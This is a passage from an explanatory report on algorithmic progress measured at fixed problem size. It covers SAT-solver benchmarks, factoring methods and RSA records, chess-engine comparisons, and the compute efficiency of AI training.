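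The real set of instances makes this problem worse. Its designers graded instances from competitions in 2009 and 2012 by difficulty and then sampled them along a bell curve, which left many with similar difficulty. A modest speedup can therefore bring many of them within the time limit at once. But a solver that already solves 195 of 200 instances can increase its lead by at most five.

The lead of 33 on the old machine also depends on Grasp. Without it, the best old solver would be zChaff, which solved 48 instances, and the lead would be 58. Grasp's result is odd because it solved only three more instances on a machine two decades newer.

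Wrong answers may be part of the explanation, since Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" for this reason in *The SAT Museum*. On one instance, zChaff and Grasp reported a solution, zChaff within 0.1 seconds, but every other solver found that none existed. They counted nine more contradictions among the old solvers on the new machine, even without the instances that only zChaff claimed to solve. Correcting these errors would make algorithmic progress look larger relative to hardware progress.

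Some newer solvers may depend on newer hardware. Of the three new solvers, MapleSat19 solved the most instances on the 2019 machine but the fewest on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning suit modern processors. If so, part of its improvement over older solvers would appear only on recent machines, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware.

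### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues collected the winning solvers of past competitions, along with Grasp, and repaired them to run on modern systems. Several of the old programs silently cut off clauses beyond a fixed length, which could produce wrong answers. After the repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any instance.

They then ran 24 solvers on the same type of 2016 machine, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The instances came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. The 2002 set has 100 instances, the 2011 set has 300 and the others have 400 each. The next table shows how many instances nine of the solvers each solved, using counts from a later talk by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*.

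| Solver | 2002 set | 2011 set | 2019 set | 2020 set | 2021 set | 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 57 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 32 | 24 | 51 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 64 | 156 | 135 | 83 | 118 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 178 | 112 | 184 | 190 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 187 | 140 | 184 | 191 |
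| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 217 | 179 | 228 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 258 | 248 | 276 | 276 |
| Kissat (2022) | 80 | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 |

The 2002 column is the best evidence of progress at fixed problem size, because the same 100 instances have been available for two decades. The number solved rose from 32 in 2001 to 67 in 2008 and 80 in 2020. A 2019 winner also solved 80, so the total had stopped rising by then.

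Measured by the percentage drop in unsolved instances, solvers have improved about as much on the oldest instances as on newer ones. Between MiniSat in 2008 and Kissat in 2022, the number of unsolved instances in the 2002 set fell from 33 to 20, a drop of 39%. The drop was between 35% and 57% in each of the other five sets.

The newer sets also exaggerate the improvement over MiniSat. Froleyks and colleagues report that the organizers of the 2020 competition removed every newly submitted instance that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes. This left 1,012 of the 1,260 submissions, from which they chose 300. The filter guarantees that MiniSat does badly, and later solvers beat it by the most on the 2020 set. The 2026 SAT Competition still uses a milder version, asking each team for 20 new instances, at least ten of which must take MiniSat more than a minute.

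The old sets could be biased in the other direction, because developers test their solvers on past competitions. The 2022 winner beat the 2021 winner 290 to 284 on the 2021 set, which its developers could have used for testing. On the 2022 set, which they had not seen, it lost 281 to 284. The effect seems small compared with the gains since 2008, and modern developers are unlikely to spend much effort on instances from 2002.

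These counts do not show whether larger formulas gained more than smaller ones, because Biere and colleagues did not sort the instances by number of variables or clauses.

### Has progress stalled?

Biere and colleagues began their project partly to answer the claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. They name Marques-Silva and Sakallah, the inventors of Grasp, as notable proponents of this claim, and argue that their own results disprove it. They describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

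In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) tested solvers on a pool of 5,355 instances. Grasp, from 1997, solved 795, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 3,027 and the 2021 version of Kissat solved 3,953. Progress continued but slowed by this measure, from about 200 additional instances per year between 1997 and 2008 to about 70 per year between 2008 and 2021. The remaining instances are harder, so each one may represent a larger advance. The researchers acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since all of them have organized or entered SAT competitions.

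The causes of the jumps are also uncertain. Biere and colleagues credit one around 2006 to preprocessing, the SAT counterpart of presolve. For example, a solver can eliminate the variable x from "x or d" and "(not x) or a" by replacing both clauses with "a or d", provided x appears nowhere else. SatELite-GTI, the 2005 winner, combined this kind of preprocessing with MiniSat. But by their counts, the 2005 version of MiniSat did just as well without it, solving 711 instances across all six sets, compared with 704 for the combination. BerkMin, a leading solver from 2003, solved 414. Most of the jump on these instances therefore came from MiniSat itself.

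Progress can also depend on how people use the solver. Many programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on a series of related formulas. In 2021, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested solvers that won competitions from 2016 to 2020 in this way, on problems where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of instances. Later work on a different task found that CaDiCaL performed far better than MiniSat.

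Newer winners do not always do better on older instances. The 2023 winner, a version of CaDiCaL, solved 285 instances from that year's competition, while the 2022 winner solved 232. But the 2023 winner solved fewer than the 2022 winner on all six earlier sets. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL also beat the 2022 winner on the 2023 instances, solving 256. Several teams seemed to have submitted formulas that suited their own methods, so Biere and colleagues ask whether requiring entrants to supply new instances had biased the test.

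Researchers do not seem to need ever more computing to find improvements. A full test on 400 instances, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, takes at most 23 days on a single processor core, and researchers can spread it over many cores. Froleyks and colleagues note that several past advances required only small changes to an established solver. To encourage more such changes, the competition has offered a track for solvers that differ from an existing one by no more than 1,000 characters.

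### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Kissat won all three categories of the main track in 2024, well ahead of the other entrants, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. Its developers entered essentially the same program the next year (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*), so one year's progress can be estimated on a single set of instances.

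*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances and Kissat solved 321. The competition ranks solvers by their average time, counting each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. On this score, the winner was 6.5% better than Kissat. The gain came entirely from satisfiable formulas, of which the winner solved 173 and Kissat 163. Kissat solved more of the unsatisfiable formulas, 158 to 154.

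SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 276 instances. The organizers chose a new set of instances, so this number doesn't mean that solvers became worse. The winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries. In the pigeon problem, for example, swapping two pigeons makes no difference, so a solver can waste time on rearrangements of an assignment that has already failed. Five pigeons have 120 possible orders and ten have 3.6 million. Satsuma adds clauses that rule out many of these duplicates. The possible saving therefore grows with the number of pigeons, so the gain here depends on the size of the instance as well as its difficulty. *Satsuma* (2026) reports that the program also speeds up Kissat on ordinary competition instances.

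Extra computing helped little in the other 2026 tracks. The best solver on 32 cores solved 300 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds, which allowed 6.4 times as much total processor time as the main track's 5,000 seconds on one core. The same program on 800 cores had a limit of 200 seconds, which allowed 32 times the main track's processor time, and it solved 301 instances, only 9% more than the main track's 276.

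## Factoring large numbers

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to make it. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on factoring being hard, because anyone who can factor a user's public key can read that user's messages. The problem size is the number of digits. Unlike logic formulas of the same size, hard numbers of the same length take about the same time to factor, so their length is a good measure of their difficulty.

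The two leading methods are the quadratic sieve, from 1981, and the number field sieve, from about 1989. According to their running-time formulas, the number field sieve is about three times slower than the quadratic sieve for 100-digit numbers and about 270 times faster for 250-digit numbers.

### The quadratic sieve

Some numbers are easy to factor as a difference of two squares. For example, 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Few numbers give way so easily, but it is enough to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number N. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, demonstrates this with N = 2041:

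| x | x² − 2041 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 |

None of the four values is a square, but every prime appears an even number of times in their product, so the product is a square, 50,400². Each value differs from its x² by 2041, so 50,400² differs from (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² = 5,402,838² by a multiple of 2041. The greatest common divisor of 5,402,838 − 50,400 and 2041 is 13, which gives the factorization 2041 = 13 × 157.

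For a large N, the program works like this:

1. List the primes up to some limit.
2. Find many values of x² − N that have no prime factors outside the list.
3. Choose some of these values so that every prime appears an even number of times in their product.
4. Compute the common divisor. If it is 1 or N, return to step 3 and choose a different combination.

Step 2 takes most of the time. The leading method of the 1970s, which used continued fractions, divided each candidate by one prime after another. In 1981, Carl Pomerance realized that the multiples of each prime fall at regular intervals, so a program can go straight to them. In the example, 5 divides the values at x = 46, 51, 56 and so on, and at x = 49, 54, 59 and so on.

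This changed the estimated number of steps from exp(√(2 × ln N × ln ln N)) to exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)), where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(y) means e^y. Removing the factor of 2 makes the new method about 16,000 times faster at 50 digits and 2.3 million times faster at 100.

### The number field sieve

Smaller numbers are more likely to have only small prime factors. The quadratic sieve searches among numbers with slightly more than half as many digits as N. The number field sieve searches among numbers whose length grows only as about the two-thirds power of the length of N.

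The method starts by writing N in some base m. In base 12, 2041 has the digits 1, 2, 2, 1, so it equals f(12), where f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1. By luck, this polynomial splits into (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), which immediately gives 13 × 157. That almost never happens with large numbers, so the program goes on to look for pairs of whole numbers a and b for which two values both have only small prime factors:

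- a − mb
- bᵈ × f(a/b), where d is the highest power in f

It then combines pairs to get one square in the whole numbers and another in a larger number system that includes a solution of f(x) = 0. Replacing that solution with m turns the second square into a whole-number square that differs from the first by a multiple of N. The estimated number of steps is exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

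Both formulas originally relied on the unproven assumption that the numbers searched have small factors as often as random numbers do. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that AI-generated papers from Google Research have proved the number field sieve's running time without unproven assumptions. The proof doesn't make the method faster.

### How the gain grows

| Digits | Quadratic sieve, steps | Number field sieve, steps | Speedup |
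|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.35 |
| 130 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 |
| 200 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 30 |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270 |

On this calculation, the two methods break even at about 124 digits. The real crossover can be quite different because the formulas omit lower-order terms, which matter more here than in most textbook algorithms because they are in the exponent. The lecture slides *Sieve-based factoring* multiply the quadratic sieve's exponent by 1 + o(1), where the o(1) correction shrinks toward zero as N grows. At 200 digits both exponents are around 50, and a 5% error in one of them would change that method's running time 12-fold. The calculated speedup of 30 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

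The crossover in published reports is somewhat lower. Pomerance reported general agreement that the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve above 130, and that the better method in between depended on programming details and the computer. The computer mattered partly because the number field sieve is more sensitive to the amount of memory available. Microsoft's *Factoring large numbers with quadratic sieve* gives a crossover of about 110 digits. A team that factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve in 1996 used an estimated 15% of the computer time the quadratic sieve would have needed, a speedup of almost 7, compared with 1.3 in the table.

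In a recent test on a 100-digit number, whether the number field sieve was faster than the quadratic sieve depended on which programs were compared. Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, timed several programs on the same number. The number field sieve took 263 seconds in CADO-NFS, a standard factoring package. The quadratic sieve took 292 seconds in the same package, but only 106 to 122 seconds in YAFU, a more heavily tuned program, which is less than half the number field sieve's time.

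The formulas are better at predicting how fast costs rise. Januszewski and Heinrichs ran their own quadratic sieve on seven numbers of 100 to 155 digits, and the cost grew as the formula raised to the power 1.04. For the number field sieve, the formula implies that a 260-digit number should take 2.6 times as much work as a 250-digit one. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 250-digit record, estimated about three times as much in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

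### The record numbers

| Year | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 71 | quadratic sieve |
| 1990 | 116 | quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve |
| 1996 | 130 | number field sieve |
| 1999 | 155 | number field sieve |
| 2009 | 232 | number field sieve |
| 2020 | 250 | number field sieve |
| 2026 | 270 | number field sieve |

Factoring the 71-digit number took 9.5 hours on a Cray supercomputer, according to Pomerance's earlier paper *The Quadratic Sieve Factoring Algorithm*. Factoring the 129-digit number took about 600 volunteers eight months.

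Grace found in 2013 that the record for the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while the computing power used had risen about 10,000-fold. It was unclear how much of that rise came from better hardware and how much from using more hardware. But computing power alone can't explain the growth in the record. By the quadratic sieve's formula, 10,000 times more computing would have raised the 1990 record from 116 digits to about 167, whereas twenty years of growth at 5.5 digits a year would raise it to 226.

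Growth then slowed to about 1.8 digits a year between 2009 and 2020, before rising to about 3 a year between 2020 and 2026. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260, one of a series of challenge numbers published by RSA Security. According to Januszewski and Heinrichs, Lu used a version of CADO-NFS adapted for graphics processors, with help from Cognition's AI agent Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

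*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years. Neither record needed a new algorithm. RSA-896 was still the public record on December 1, 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA. Rumors of a much faster factoring method spread in late November, but *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) found no confirmation.

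The record for factoring with the quadratic sieve rose from 135 digits in 2002 to 140 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. In July 2026, Januszewski and Heinrichs used it to factor a 155-digit number that the number field sieve had factored 27 years earlier. The long gap overstates the quadratic sieve's disadvantage, since few people were still trying to set records with it. The 2026 run needed only 701 GPU-hours.

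These efforts also provide evidence about progress at fixed size. The first quadratic sieve factorization of the 140-digit challenge number took about 6,000 core-hours, and Ben Buhrow, YAFU's developer, later cut this to 1,791. Some of the reduction may come from faster processor cores. At 100 digits, YAFU's quadratic sieve is faster than the one in CADO-NFS because of how it is programmed, and the gap is about as large as the calculated difference between the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve at that size.

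### Whether small numbers would have been enough

Someone who factored only 80-digit numbers would have had no reason to use the number field sieve, which is slower at that size and much harder to program. It is less clear whether anyone would have invented it if no one had tried to factor larger numbers.

Pomerance's history suggests that the wish to factor larger numbers mattered a great deal. When RSA appeared in the late 1970s, it became important to predict how hard it would be to factor numbers too large for any computer at the time. Richard Schroeppel worked out a way to estimate this, then used the analysis to design a forerunner of the quadratic sieve. Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve from a similar analysis, without any numerical experiments.

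Some of the demand for factoring large numbers was older than RSA. Since the early 20th century, volunteers in the Cunningham project had been factoring numbers just above or below a power, such as 3²²⁵ − 1. Many were satisfied with the continued-fraction method and doubted that the quadratic sieve would be competitive. In 1982, Pomerance persuaded researchers at Sandia Laboratories to try the quadratic sieve on a Cray supercomputer. The researchers soon began setting records, and Jim Davis, a member of the group, found an improvement that made the method much more practical. Sandia also had to scrap an encryption chip whose security relied on 100-digit numbers being too hard to factor.

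In a 1988 note, John Pollard proposed the number field sieve for numbers of a special form. He demonstrated it on 2¹²⁸ + 1, a 39-digit number that others had factored almost 20 years earlier, so developing the idea did not require a record-sized calculation. But in the same note he suggested a much larger target, 2⁵¹² + 1, whose unfactored part had 148 digits and was beyond the quadratic sieve. Other researchers factored it in 1990.

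Extending the method to ordinary numbers also began with theory. In 1989, Pomerance estimated how fast such an extension would be if someone could make it work, and the result was promising enough to seem worth serious effort. By 1990, Pomerance, Joe Buhler and Hendrik Lenstra had solved the remaining theoretical problems with help from an idea by Leonard Adleman, but most people in the field, including Adleman, still considered the general method purely speculative.

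This is one participant's account, but it suggests that the inventors needed an interest in large numbers more than they needed large computers. If nobody had wanted to break records, mathematicians might still have studied the method for its own sake, but they would have had much less reason to spend years turning it into a practical program.

Theoretical improvements have not always led to usable methods. Don Coppersmith proposed a version of the number field sieve that lowers the constant in the exponent from 1.923 to 1.902. At 200 digits, the formula gives a speedup of only 1.7 times, which extra overhead could easily cancel. Pomerance wrote in 1996 that people had thought the idea completely impractical, although researchers were now considering whether part of it could be useful.

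### Factoring 1024-bit keys in 2026

Users of encryption often keep the same key length for years, so attackers have a reason to look for ways to factor numbers of a fixed size with less computation. A 1024-bit key has about 309 digits. Current standards call for at least 2048 bits, but some older systems still use the shorter keys.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, says one applies to forging digital signatures and the other to factoring many keys at once.

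This is a gain at fixed size, because factoring keys of the same length now takes less computing. The gain may still depend on the number of keys, which is another kind of size. If the saving comes from sharing work between keys, an attacker with a thousand keys would save more per key than an attacker with one.

WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that DeepMind still considers keys of 2048 bits or more safe. This assessment doesn't show whether the improvement also works on longer keys. By the number field sieve's formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years, and a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit key. Even a thousandfold reduction in work would leave a 2048-bit key far too hard to factor.

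## Chess engines

People keep trying to factor longer numbers, but a chess program, or engine, always plays on 64 squares. Any improvement in chess engines is therefore progress at a fixed problem size. The amount of computing an engine uses for each move can still grow.

Engines have kept improving even when computing power is also held fixed. In recent tests, the gain was larger when the old and new engines both had more time, as measured by how much extra computing the old engine needed to match the new one. Measured in rating points, the same gain can shrink as both engines get more time.

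### How an engine chooses a move

An engine examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, and the depth of a search is the number of plies it looks ahead. At the end of each line of play, an evaluation function scores the position, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. The engine then works backward, assuming each player will choose the best move available. This procedure is called minimax.

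If every position has 30 legal moves, a search of four plies reaches 810,000 positions and a search of six plies reaches 729 million. Engines reduce this number by pruning, or skipping parts of the search. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level. If one of Black's replies to a second move wins White's queen for nothing, the engine can reject that move without examining Black's other replies. This kind of pruning, called alpha-beta, never changes the result.

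Modern engines also risk missing good moves, because they skip moves that merely look bad and search other unpromising moves less deeply. According to a guide from Stockfish, the project behind the leading free engine, version 15.1 considers an average of only about 1.5 moves per ply in a search to depth 50. This average is the effective branching factor, b, and a search to depth d examines about bᵈ positions.

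### Why pruning saves more in deeper searches

Laskos, in *Branching Factor of top engines*, measured several engines on 30 middlegame positions. The effective branching factor was 2.51 for Shredder 6, from 2002, and 1.61 for Stockfish 3, from 2013. Rounding these to 2.5 and 1.6 gives the following numbers of positions:

| Depth | b = 2.5 | b = 1.6 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 10 | 9-fold |
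| 10 | 9,537 | 110 | 87-fold |
| 15 | 931,000 | 1,153 | 808-fold |
| 20 | 91 million | 12,089 | 7,500-fold |

Each extra ply of search multiplies the saving from better pruning by about 1.56. Search depth has the same effect as problem size does for a textbook algorithm, although the board stays the same. A faster computer can search deeper, so it benefits more from better pruning.

Real searches are less regular. *Useful data*, a Stockfish project page, gives the number of positions that each version examined when searching from the starting position. Stockfish 10 (2018) examined 7.5 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 (2024) to reach depth 10. The ratio was 6.6 at depth 20, then rose to 21 at depth 30 and 338 at depth 49.

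These ratios exaggerate the gain, because a heavily pruned search misses more than a full search to the same depth. Rebel 13's *Experiments*, a chess programmer's collection of tests, matched Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, an older style of engine, at equal search depths. ProDeo scored 90% at depth 3 but only 30% at depth 12. To measure how much computing an improvement saves, testers have to play engines against each other under time limits.

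### The Elo scale

The Elo system rates players by their results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Giving the weaker engine more time until it scores 50% converts a rating gap into an amount of computing. That amount varies with the time control. In Rebel 13's tests, doubling Stockfish 9's thinking time added 109 points when it had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only about 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The slower test had only 100 games. A 100-point lead therefore equals about one doubling of computing in the fast games and more than two in the slow ones.

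### Four decades of ratings

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Roughly half of this seemed to come from hardware, but the evidence was very noisy. One estimate from the 1970s valued each extra ply of search at about 200 points, and a ply required about six times more speed. If that value also held in the 1980s, better software would have contributed almost nothing, which Grace considered implausible. The estimate also came mostly from weaker programs, and the gain per ply was already falling at higher ratings.

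The clearest evidence of software progress came from Rybka, the best engine of 2006. On equal hardware, version 4.1 was rated a little over 200 points above version 1.1. (Grace gives the gap as 204 points, but the two ratings quoted differ by 210.) Almost all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump in 2008, so this period may not be typical.

Even that jump was hard to interpret on one major rating list, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's, because the association changed its test computers at about the same time as a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, presumably from the hardware change. Other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large jump for the leading engine. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the Swedish ratings as otherwise regular from 1984 to 2018, with the 2008 jump equal to about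 four years of normal progress.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of progress in several fields, including chess and Go, to computing power. It also finds that steady improvement required exponentially more of it. Such shares are hard to interpret because software and computers improved together, and programmers wrote each engine for the machines of its time.

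### New engines on old machines

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to separate general improvements from adaptation to faster machines. It requires two matches between an old engine and a new one:

- With the old engine on its original hardware, how little computing does the new engine need to beat it?
- With the new engine on modern hardware, how much computing does the old engine need to beat it?

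If newer software improved on older software by a constant factor, the saving would be the same in both tests. A much larger saving in the second test would show that newer software is better suited to larger computers. The first test may understate what old machines can do, because few people still write engines for them.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something close to the first test. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search and estimated its rating at each limit. The rating fell from about 3,400 points on a modern computer to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486 desktop computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to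 slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

A large part of modern engines' advantage therefore remains on a slow computer. But the advantage shrank at the speed of 386 computers, the generation before the 486, where no algorithm can search much. Hippke also simulated the old computers without reducing their memory. The comparison with Kasparov assumes that human and computer ratings are on the same scale.

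In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, against a recent version of Stockfish on the same machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared two engines closer in strength and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021.

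Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period, which is three doublings of computing. Software improvements were equivalent to another five doublings. Hippke's own estimate, based on rating points, was that algorithms accounted for 50% to 70% of the improvement. These games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the shares could differ in slower games.

A hobbyist's match in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026) suggests a larger gain since then. Houdini 6, one of the top engines of 2018, had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Stockfish 18 had nine seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move on the same processor. Stockfish still won, 65.5 to 34.5, so Houdini would have needed more than 100 times as much computing to match it.

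### Neural-network evaluation

In August 2020, the Stockfish project added a small neural network to replace the evaluation rules experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* explains that a chess move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the engine can reuse the rest. The technique, which came from programs for the Japanese game shogi, runs efficiently on an ordinary processor. When developers switched off the reuse in a 2023 version, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

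The network still slowed evaluation, and the Chessprogramming wiki reports that it roughly halved the search speed, but its better evaluations more than made up for this. In a test of 60,000 games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the new evaluation gained 93 points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one, it gained 89.

Larger neural networks are less suited to old machines. In Hippke's 2020 tests, Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around one, reached a rating of about 3,000 points at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing to play at that level.

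Progress has continued since the switch. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to another 44.

### How the gap changes with thinking time

The Stockfish project has also compared versions 14 and 17 in games that gave each side either 10 or 60 seconds, plus a small amount per move. Some games started from balanced openings and some from positions that favored one side, and the engines played each opening twice with the colors swapped.

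| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Rating lead, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Rating lead, lopsided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Time version 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times as much | about 16 times as much |

The computing saved rose from about sixfold in the shorter games to sixteenfold in the longer ones, even though the rating lead fell or stayed the same. The gain therefore depends on size, if the amount of computing is treated as the problem size. The sixteenfold figure is an extrapolation, because the testers gave version 14 at most eight times as much time in the longer games, and it was still losing.

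Extra time also helps an engine less when it already plays very well, so a large saving in computing can correspond to a small difference in results. In the 60-second games from balanced openings, version 17 scored only about 60%.

Computer Chess Index (2026) shows a similar decline in rating gaps over a longer period:

| Versions | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|
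| Stockfish 8 to 18 | 521 | 348 | 356 |
| Stockfish 11 to 12 (the switch to neural evaluation) | 168 | 105 | 90 |

Draws explain much of this. Suppose an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It has won almost all the decisive games, but its score of 58.5% gives it a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give it a lead of about 390. If an opponent can always secure a draw in half the games, even a perfect player can't score more than 75%, a lead of 191 points.

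When versions 14 and 17 played from balanced openings, 62% of game pairs were tied at 60 seconds, up from 45% at 10 seconds. Lopsided openings produced far fewer tied pairs, and the rating lead from those openings hardly changed.

In the forum discussion *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), the tester John Kominek reports that the rating gaps between recent Stockfish versions are largest when the engines search only about 16,000 to 262,000 positions per move. A modern computer searches that many in a fraction of a second. With even fewer positions, the gaps narrow again because the engines are too weak to exploit each other's mistakes.

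Kominek also found that ratings can mislead when versions don't play each other. When each version's stronger settings played only its own weaker settings, Stockfish 10 reached a rating above 4,000, while versions 12 to 15.1 leveled off at around 3,600. Kominek expects that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 in a direct match with the same amount of computing.

### The cost of development

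All these comparisons count only the computing that an engine uses during a game, and developers may have used far more to build it. Developers trained the first Stockfish networks on millions of positions. They trained the Stockfish 18 network on more than 100 billion and the Stockfish 19 network on hundreds of billions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish needs only an ordinary processor to play, but the project trains its networks on graphics processors. Stockfish 18 can beat any human on old or low-end hardware, but nobody could have produced its network on a 1994 desktop computer.

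A commenter on Christiano's proposal gives a starker example from the board game Go. KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while examining almost no future moves. The commenter says older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. Christiano wanted testers to exclude any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old engine could have used, or at least to measure how much it contributed.

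Using an engine without a neural network doesn't fully solve this. Experts wrote the rules in Stockfish's older evaluation, but the project tuned them through huge numbers of test games. Rebel 13 says that programmers realized around 2011 or 2012 how many games they needed to confirm a small improvement, and began playing 10,000 to 20,000 or more very fast games per change.

The 60,000-game test of neural evaluation had a margin of error of about 2 points, roughly the gain from a 1% increase in speed in games of that length. If games last 60 moves, such a test takes up to 22 days on one processor core. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many games, so confirming smaller improvements requires much more computing.

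The individual games can still be short. When each game got 16 times as much processor time, the network gained almost as many points as it had in ten-second games on a single core, so its developers could have discovered most of its value in the short games.

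## Training AI models to a fixed level of performance

AI developers keep training larger models, so to measure progress at a fixed problem size, researchers pick a result that a past model achieved and measure how little training compute is needed to match it.

By this measure, progress has been fast. The compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In a public contest to train a small language model on fixed hardware, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 77 seconds in about two years. Estimates for larger language models range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. The highest estimates include gains made with help from even larger models, so they are weak evidence that progress would continue if models stopped growing.

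### Image recognition

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories better than any earlier program. Training it took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 popular networks, with few changes to their settings, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That is equivalent to halving the compute every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold reduction a year.

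These savings appear at AlexNet's scale and below, so nobody needed a larger training run to benefit from them. Finding them may still have depended on larger runs, since most developers were trying to beat AlexNet's performance rather than match it with less compute.

Some modern ideas help even at much smaller scales. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network that read handwritten zip codes. They cut its error rate by more than half without extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, performed poorly with the same compute as the 1989 original.

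### A statistical estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to compare networks at the scales their developers had chosen. They collected published results for more than a hundred image classifiers and fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images / AlexNet's training images)

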